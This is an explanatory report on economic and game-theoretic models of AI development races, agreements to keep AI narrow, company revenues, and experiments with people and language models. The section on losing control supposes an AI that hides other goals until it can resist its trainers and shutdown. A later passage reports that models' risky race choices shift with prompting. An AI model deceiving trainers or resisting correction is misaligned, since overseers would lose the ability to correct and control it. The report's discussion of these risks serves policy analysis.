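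A small number of runs with explosive growth account for much of the 3.6 average, and a few of them ended with Agent World several orders of magnitude richer. Agent World's median growth rate is 4.6% a year, which over 20 years produces an economy only about 1.65 times as large as 2.0% growth does. A 65% gain is still enormous, but a government that expected the typical result would have much less reason to break an agreement than one that expected the average.

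The number of agents that a unit of computing can run influenced the result most, followed by the share of GDP spent on hardware and how good agents are at research. There is no direct evidence for the number of agents per unit or for their research ability, and Sytsma labels both "highly speculative". He lets the number of agents per unit vary a thousandfold, so it was almost certain to have a large effect. Even that range may be too pessimistic about how efficient agents will be. His figure for the computing power of the human brain implies that a day of an agent's work takes about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day, which is what a machine performing 10^15 operations a second does in a day. The most efficient agents in his range start out needing about 100 petaFLOP-days.

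Growth barely improved when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. When they made up at least 90%, the economy was growing more than 30 percentage points a year faster than in Tool World by 2045, although the report gives lower figures of 15 and 25 points elsewhere. If this is right, a country that cheated by secretly running a few agents would gain little, and one that ran enough to transform its economy would need data centres that are hard to hide.

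### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also asks how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be to make up for the lost growth. He adds up each world's output through 2045, discounting future output by 8% a year because people value distant income less. He then adjusts for risk aversion because Agent World's results vary widely.

A planner who doesn't mind risk much would need 23% more output in Tool World to find it as attractive as Agent World. That extra output is worth about 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A very cautious planner gives little weight to the explosive runs and would need only 10% more, worth 1.2 times GDP, or about $32 trillion for the United States. These amounts are totals for the 20 years, not annual figures. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, they would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

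In the invented example at the start, winning a race to AGI was worth ten times as much as keeping the agreement. RAND estimates that, for a whole economy, agents would be worth only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as tools through 2045. Most of the extra growth comes late in the period, so discounting reduces its present value.

Sytsma calls the bar for choosing tools relatively modest, given how much people would pay to avoid extinction. His formula also gives a rough idea of how much danger would cancel the gain from agents. The least cautious of his five planners would prefer tools if agents brought more than about a 10% chance of an immediate catastrophe that reduced all output to zero. The other four would refuse any such chance, because the formula treats a total loss as infinitely bad for them. That is too strict to guide policy, but it shows that even a small risk can outweigh large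 economic gains.

In the median run, enabling agents to start copying themselves a year earlier is also worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or roughly $1.4 trillion a month for the United States. A government that believed this would resent every month of delay caused by an agreement, even if it had no rival.

### What the comparison leaves out

All of these figures are based on the assumption that agents are safe and do what people want. They are estimates of the potential gain and don't account for the chance of catastrophe, which a developer has to judge separately. Sytsma also assumes that agents can substitute perfectly for people and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or political resistance. If people and agents needed each other to get work done, the human workforce would still limit growth and Agent World's advantage would shrink.

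The model also undervalues tools. In Tool World, AI raises output only by speeding up research, so when a nurse or accountant works faster with an AI assistant, the time saved adds nothing directly to output. The report cites estimates that such tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of jobs. A one-time gain at the top of that range would be almost as large as the 65% gap in the typical run.

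The bigger problem for assessing an agreement to keep AI narrow is that the model's two worlds differ in both generality and autonomy. Narrow agents such as self-driving cars belong in neither world, so the model can't be used to estimate how much an agreement that allowed them would give up.

Finally, the gain goes to an entire economy, so a company that broke an agreement would collect only part of it. Customers would benefit from cheaper services, and competitors would copy what they could. A country would keep more of the gain, and it might also gain power over a rival that had kept its AI narrow. But the model contains only one economy, so it doesn't cover what happens to countries that fall behind.

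### When an early lead becomes permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) addresses part of this gap with a separate model of two competing countries or blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that the difference in income keeps widening and no policy available to the follower can close it in time. A temporary head start, which Sytsma calls a first-mover advantage, may or may not become a decisive one.

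The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. These gaps tend to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but they can also widen one another. The leader learns from wide use how to improve its AI, and better AI is worth using more widely. The income from both pays for more hardware.

If hardware is plentiful, the lead keeps growing when *c* × *d* is greater than *a* × *b*. Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would shrink on their own, *c* is how strongly wider use improves quality, and *d* is how strongly better quality increases use. For example, if *a* and *b* are both 0.2 a year and *c* and *d* are both 0.9, the lead grows because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. If *a* and *b* are both 0.25, *c* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.1, the follower catches up because 0.005 is less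 than 0.0625.

The leader also pulls away if its better AI is good enough at AI research to widen the gap in quality, a process often called an intelligence explosion. The lead then grows even if the other feedbacks are weak.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead eventually faded in about 21% of them. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28%, the lead grew more slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

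A longer head start made extreme dominance more common. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. But the lead faded in about 20% of runs, however long the head start was. These results seem to support Aschenbrenner's fear of even a short delay.

However, 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap included an intelligence explosion. The simulations drew the strength of AI's effect on its own improvement evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, where any positive number means an explosion. About five in eight runs, or 2,500, therefore had one because of the range chosen. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) reached a hundredfold gap, and the lead faded in a little over half. The percentages show what follows from an intelligence explosion, but a government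 can't use them to estimate how likely one is, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts.

He also tested whether the follower could recover after the leader had become five times richer. The stronger of two policies restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its construction of new hardware. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the medium-strength version prevented it in 67.5% of those without an intelligence explosion but only 6% of those with one. The strong version raised the share in runs with an explosion to 11.5%. Acting earlier helped more, but even then the strong version prevented the gap in only about a quarter of those runs.

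The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest when breaking an agreement would benefit the violator most. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has less time to respond than one that doesn't, because it has to catch a violation before the violator gets far ahead.

These results may not carry over to a narrowness agreement, because both blocs in the model are already building AGI and neither has promised to stop. A party that had kept its promise might have to start from narrow systems, which could take longer than the two-year maximum in the simulations. The model also leaves out the decision to defect, which other RAND researchers have studied as a game. It covers the income of whole blocs, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage a company would get.

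### What companies earn from general models

Company accounts give more direct evidence of the commercial incentive. Anthropic, which sells the general-purpose Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public, and updated them in November. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, but that growth had slowed. Interim results like these are not normally audited, so they are less certain than a full year's accounts.

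Sacra also estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. This outside, unaudited figure is what the company would earn in a year at that pace. Companies typically calculate annualised revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026), so it can be misleading when sales change quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, so outsiders can't compare the two companies using matching public accounts.

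High revenue has not yet brought steady profits. Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, largely because it had bought $5 billion of computing capacity on expensive short-term contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the company has also committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing through 2045. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with such commitments needs its sales to keep growing, so accepting limits on its products is costly even if its managers think the limits are wise.

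All of this revenue comes from existing models, but even an agreement that let Anthropic keep selling them could hurt its shareholders. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion before the share sale, which is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. They were paying for future growth, and part of that growth presumably depends on more capable systems.

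There is no good equivalent figure for narrow AI. The developers of AlphaFold 3 and GenCast are part of a much larger company, and the European Centre, which runs its own AI weather model, is a public body. Much of the money narrow AI makes is also counted as sales of other products, such as a drug found with the help of a protein model. Anthropic's revenue therefore shows that general models sell extremely well, but not how much more they are worth than narrow ones.

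## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of how a race raises risk

A large prize gives developers a reason to hurry, and one way to save time is to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the chance of catastrophe as depending on how careful the racers choose to be, whereas the invented example at the start treated it as a fixed number. The paper then works out how careful they would be in a Nash equilibrium.

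Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

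µ determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest, fully careful team by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 4, dropping them closes only a quarter of the gap.

A team gets a utility of 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model doesn't cover teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

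### Precautions when nobody knows who is ahead

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams face the same choice. In equilibrium they therefore choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

To find *s*, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

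- The team now wins a few races that it would have narrowly lost. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is smaller when capabilities vary more, because fewer races are close.
- Its own victory is worth *s*, since its AI works with probability *s*, and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the extra wins are worth ε*se*/µ.
- In the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. This costs ε/*n*.

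In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions and the chance is zero.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both started at 0.8, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 and lose 0.005, so both would keep cutting. If both started at 0.3, a team making the same cut would gain 0.003 and lose 0.005, so both would raise their safety instead.

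Both teams would be better off if they agreed to take full precautions. Each would then win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the equilibrium. But if team B keeps the agreement, team A does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which raises A's expected payoff to 0.54 and lowers B's to 0.33. This is the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma again, but the gain is only 0.04, so a modest penalty could deter cheating if the teams could observe each other's precautions.

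### Why more information can make the race more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, this is *x*/2. A weak team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.1, and even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the level that every team chose when none knew any team's capability, including its own. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third, and the chance of disaster is 67%.

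Knowing that it is weak makes a team more reckless, because it would rarely have won anyway and so endangers few victories by cutting precautions. Without any knowledge of the teams' strengths, it would expect to win half its races and would endanger many more. Stronger teams expect weak teams to cut precautions, so they cut their own to stay ahead.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. For example, if Δ is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the second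 team expects 0.3 whether it overtakes or stays behind. When Δ is close to zero, the leader takes almost no precautions.

When teams know only their own capability, and µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − *n*µ / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

When all capabilities are public, it is

1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*)

without the last term if µ is less than *e*. With µ = 1, the formulas give these results.

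| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A fifth team adds 5 percentage points to the risk when teams know nothing about capabilities, and about 3 points in the other two cases. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. At µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is very unlikely to be weak.

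### Enmity and agreements

Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ, which depends largely on the technology. They see more hope in reducing enmity (*e*) by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information, the risk falls from 50% at *e* = 1 to 33% at *e* = 0.75, and to zero at *e* = 0.5.

A contract to share the winnings could have this effect. Suppose two companies start at *e* = 1, and the contract requires the winner to give the loser a third of its gains. The loser then gets half as much as the winner, equivalent to *e* = 0.5. By contrast, a government that expects a rival's lead to become permanent, as in Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage, has reason to think that *e* is close to 1.

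If there were less enmity between the parties to an agreement to keep AI narrow, and each could accept the other's success, each would gain less by cheating, and a race that followed a breach would be less dangerous. An agreement that only banned AGI and left the parties just as afraid of each other would lack this protection.

The results on information suggest that inspections could make a race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed, since each side would know more about how far the other had got. But inspections are meant to prevent the race, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. In their model, an agreement that made all capabilities public would still lower the risk in a later race from 50% to 42% if it also halved enmity. Without the drop in enmity, the openness would raise the risk to 67%.

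All of these percentages depend on µ, which nobody has measured. With two teams and *e* = 1, raising µ from 1 to 4 reduces the risk to zero if teams know nothing about capabilities, to 8% if each team knows only its own, and to 23% if each knows everyone's. The model is more useful for identifying what makes a race more or less dangerous than for estimating the danger of a real one.

The model also can't show whether a developer would keep its AI narrow, because every team tries to build the powerful system and one always succeeds. Later models give developers the option to hold back. The model also assumes that danger depends only on the winner's precautions, so four careless teams do no harm if a careful one beats them. In reality, a losing team might cause an accident before the race ends or finish its own dangerous system afterwards.

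### How people behave in a repeated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people behave under this kind of pressure. The study was completed by 340 people recruited online. Each played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

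The payoffs follow earlier models, including *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which developers share a fixed market in proportion to their speed. In the experiment, the market was worth 4 units a round, and playing Safe cost 1. Two Safe players therefore each got 2 and paid 1. If one played Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and paid nothing, while the Safe player got 1.6 and still paid 1.

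| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival plays Safe | Your payoff if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe paid 1.4 more in every round, whatever the rival did. At the end of the race, the player who had made the most progress won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. The winner then risked a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk and kept their earnings from the rounds.

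At the two higher maximums, two careful players earn more than two careless ones, but a player can get ahead of a careful rival by taking little risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Even with the 90% maximum, that round carries only a 10% risk, and the expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for a tie between two Safe players. The rival can respond with an Unsafe round of its own, so both players can take on more risk in small steps, much as the teams do in the 2013 model.

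From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to affect how they played, but it did not.

They added the 10% group only after seeing these results. In a direct comparison, people in that group played Unsafe significantly more often, but the difference was no longer statistically clear in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

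The rival's previous move predicted behaviour better. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. If developers copy one another's carelessness, a small breach of an agreement could spread quickly. However, this analysis was exploratory, and in another model that accounted for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was about a third as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

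The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, although the paper's title comes from this claim. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step of lead went with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance in a regression that left out the player's opening move. After players had played Unsafe themselves, those who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to do it again. The rules also give players who are behind a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. Unlike an AI catastrophe, which would harm the losers too, a setback in the game can happen only to a winner, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units at almost no risk.

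Domingos and Han also modelled a population in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more. The strategies included always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 10%, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and opening with Safe was better only at 90%. So conditional restraint, which many agreements rely on, did best only when carelessness was very dangerous for the careless player. The people in the experiment reacted to danger much less sharply, and the model matched their choices only after Domingos and Han added a lot of random behaviour.

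### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models in place of people. Developers increasingly use such models as agents, so their behaviour could matter in a real race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models chose it much more often, between 73% and 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time, close to the 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano.

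The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people exclude the first round, and each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
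| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models played Unsafe less often as the danger rose, while the two OpenAI models barely changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, playing Unsafe almost always when the danger was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Models with similar averages could still follow different patterns from round to round. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next choice, as it was for people, but it barely predicted GPT-5 nano's.

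Instructions could override most of these differences. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let AI agents run its development could therefore make them more or less reckless by changing the description it gave them.

They also ran races with three, four and five players. The 2013 model would generally predict more danger as the number of teams grows. GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in these races, and GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%, so neither rate rose steadily. But adding players also changed the payoffs in each round, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of players.

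It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not in the comparison. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. Larger models may do much better, but an Unsafe move is not necessarily a deliberate choice to take a risk.

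In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much wider range of conflicts, but without repeated rounds. They used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. In 39% of cases, the 15 models did not choose the action that was best for both sides combined. In the scenarios built as prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. A government that asked an AI system whether to honour an arms agreement could therefore get opposite advice depending on which system it used. Changes to the game, such as adding a mediator, improved outcomes by up to 31%.

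### From racing to catastrophe

Losing £2 in an experiment is far less serious than a global disaster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could lead to such a disaster in three ways: the rival might win, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether.

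The danger of losing control comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Training rewards a system for behaving well, but doesn't show why it does. A system with other goals might do what its trainers wanted until it was powerful enough to resist them. If it were far more capable than people, they might be unable to switch it off. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and Rendall and colleagues don't claim it is certain.

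Racing raises the risk in several ways. Developers have less time to solve the problem, and they move money and staff from safety research to speeding up development. Rivals also find it harder to cooperate on safety, and secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the risks. In the 2013 model, all of this would appear as a lower *s*.

Developers can also disagree about what is safe, which the 2013 model doesn't allow for. Even if nearly all of them are cautious, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each consider releasing a system that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people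 who dismissed safety concerns. A narrowness agreement between a few leading companies would therefore leave this danger in place unless it also covered the other developers or could stop them.

Fear of losing can make even careful people accept great danger. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who expect that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone who believed the slogan would have an enmity above 1, outside the range that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

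Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should respond to this danger by racing to build a large lead, because it could then spend part of that lead on safety. The 2013 model partly supports him. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions. But the model sets the gap between teams at random and leaves out the danger of trying to widen it. Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States had built such a lead, and that an American government might not use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

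A race could also cause a catastrophe before anyone built superintelligence. Countries that rushed to put AI into their armed forces might let it make decisions about nuclear weapons, or leave people too little time to think in a crisis. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so two rival governments could each believe they were stronger. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might strike first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that still looked harmless, but they think the risk would rise if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would make such a crisis more dangerous.

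Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Its public statements and behaviour don't clearly suggest that it is, although a secret programme would be hard to rule out. If China isn't racing, an American government that raced because it expected China to could give China a reason to start.

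## Models in which a developer may choose to hold back

Unlike the 2013 model, several later models let a player hold back. Depending on the model, holding back can mean deploying a finished system later, developing AGI more carefully, or not building it at all. Under an agreement to keep AI narrow, developers would hold back by not building AGI, so results about later deployment or more careful development don't automatically apply.

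### How the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, would not deter developers from racing, because a developer who waits would suffer it too.

In his model, two players are close to AGI, and each can deploy it or wait. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is aligned with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan thinks is close to zero. The expected payoffs are

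Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both lines contain the same catastrophe term, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better by (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. A player therefore prefers to deploy first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), and *D* does not affect that threshold.

Suppose π is 0.8, *V* is 10, *I* is 1, *S* is 0 and *D* is 100. The leader expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the follower expects −20. A developer expects to lose by deploying, but it expects to lose 7 more if its rival deploys instead. If *D* rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −193 and −200, and the difference is still 7.

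Tan's "suicide region" is the range of *V* in which a player would rather lead than follow even though it expects a loss from leading. In this example the region starts at a *V* of 1.25 and ends where the leader breaks even, at about 26 if *D* is 100 and about 251 if *D* is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the region larger.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinced everyone of the danger, would not slow the race by itself, and could speed it up if each player thought its own system was safer than its rival's. A player that believed it was 5 percentage points safer would gain another 5 from going first if *D* were 100, and another 50 if *D* were 1,000. He says that the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have justified joining the race in this way.

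### When the cancellation fails

The catastrophe term cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy when the player waits, and the rival's system is just as dangerous as the player's. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't strike survives. Waiting then has a payoff of about zero, so *D* stays in the calculation and a larger *D* deters an attack. But if both sides kept an agreement not to build AGI, waiting would also mean survival, and Tan's formula for the nuclear case would apply.

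To see how much certainty the argument needs, let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. If *S* is 0, deploying is better than waiting by

π*V* − *I* − (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*

and *D* drops out only when *r* is exactly 1. In the example, waiting is better if *r* is below 65%. If *D* is 1,000, waiting is better unless the player is at least 96.5% sure that the rival will deploy. A larger catastrophe therefore deters everyone except those who are almost certain that the rival will go ahead.

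Waiting can also reduce the danger when the rival deploys. In Tan's model, π, the chance that a system is safe, equals 1 − *e*^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research raises π. If λ is 0.5 a year, π is 63% after two years and 86% after four. A rival that no longer feared losing might take the extra two years. The comparison between leading and following omits this benefit because it uses the same deployment date for both. In the example, waiting is the better choice if it raises the chance that the rival's system is safe by more than 7 percentage points. If *D* is 1,000, an increase of more than 0.7 points is enough.

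In a discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the post's author notes that if the loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, and the risk is high enough, each side would do better to pause whatever the other did. This is because each project that stopped would remove a separate danger.

Tan accepts part of this. If monitoring shows that the rival can't deploy for a long time, he says, a player can go back to weighing the benefits of AGI against its risks. But he expects a sprint once either side gets close, and he doubts voluntary pauses would work because they leave the prize unchanged. He suggests making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. A deposit of 2*D* would make the leader as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires, but he acknowledges that nobody could afford one based on the cost of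 global ruin. The players could also share the prize. In the example, the follower would need about 49% of it.

Tan's pessimism about pauses comes largely from where the model begins. He says it describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The model explains well why an agreement would be hard to restore after both sides had stopped believing in it, but it doesn't show that they would stop.

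### RAND's condition for cooperation

Abraham and colleagues at RAND study an earlier decision, when two countries choose how fast to develop AGI. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One country is certain to get AGI first and gains *A*, while the other gains a smaller benefit, *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

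Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 30%. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Its own choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6 | 4.4 − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | 7.6 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains 1.6 and loses *c*. In general, the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is greater, the game is a stag hunt, so both can stay at baseline if they trust each other.

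Tan's cancellation appears only in the right-hand column, where both choices include *c*. The two models therefore imply the same response to a rival that is certain to race, but in RAND's model the rival's choice is open.

Even in the right-hand column, *c* cancels only because one careless country creates the whole danger. If a second careless country added more than 1.6 to the cost, staying careful would be better even against a rival that accelerated. Similarly, in the invented example at the start, joining the race stopped being worthwhile once the danger passed 52%. Abraham and colleagues say that allowing for the extra danger from a second careless country would change the game.

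They also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose both countries promise to stay at baseline, and to accelerate permanently if the other breaks its promise. If *c* is 1, a single round of the example is a prisoner's dilemma. But over many rounds, a defector benefits from its better odds only if AGI arrives before the rival responds. Otherwise, it has started a race that leaves both worse off by *c*. If the countries earn nothing in the meantime, and a breach is discovered after one round, they keep their promises as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 62.5%. If that chance is 10%, a breach would not be worthwhile even if it stayed secret for nine rounds.

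These calculations assume that the cheat's head start disappears as soon as the rival responds. Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage suggests that this assumption could be badly wrong if AI is already speeding up its own improvement.

A long wait for AGI makes cooperation easier if careful development earns more in the meantime, because the extra income adds up. The wait makes cooperation harder if faster development earns more, which may well be true for companies, since better models attract customers long before anyone has AGI.

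A narrowness agreement would be harder to keep than the cooperation in this model, where someone always builds AGI and cooperating only means building it more carefully. With *A* at 10 and *B* at 2, cooperation would always be an equilibrium if *c* were above 4, even if accelerating guaranteed victory. Under an agreement not to build AGI, countries that complied would get only the value of narrow AI, and a lone defector would face no competitor. If narrow AI were worth 1, *c* would have to exceed 9 to deter that defector. Parties would therefore need to fear AGI much more to give it up than to slow it down, unless they valued narrow AI much more highly.

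### The leader and the laggard

The two countries in RAND's model start out equal. Roussel and colleagues instead model a frontrunner and a laggard competing to build superintelligence, and each can race or pause. Racing improves a player's odds of winning against a rival that pauses, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A winner that paused has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured relative to that. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

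If the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) and luck has little effect on who wins, their formulas give these results for different values of *C*.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Only the laggard races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
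| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

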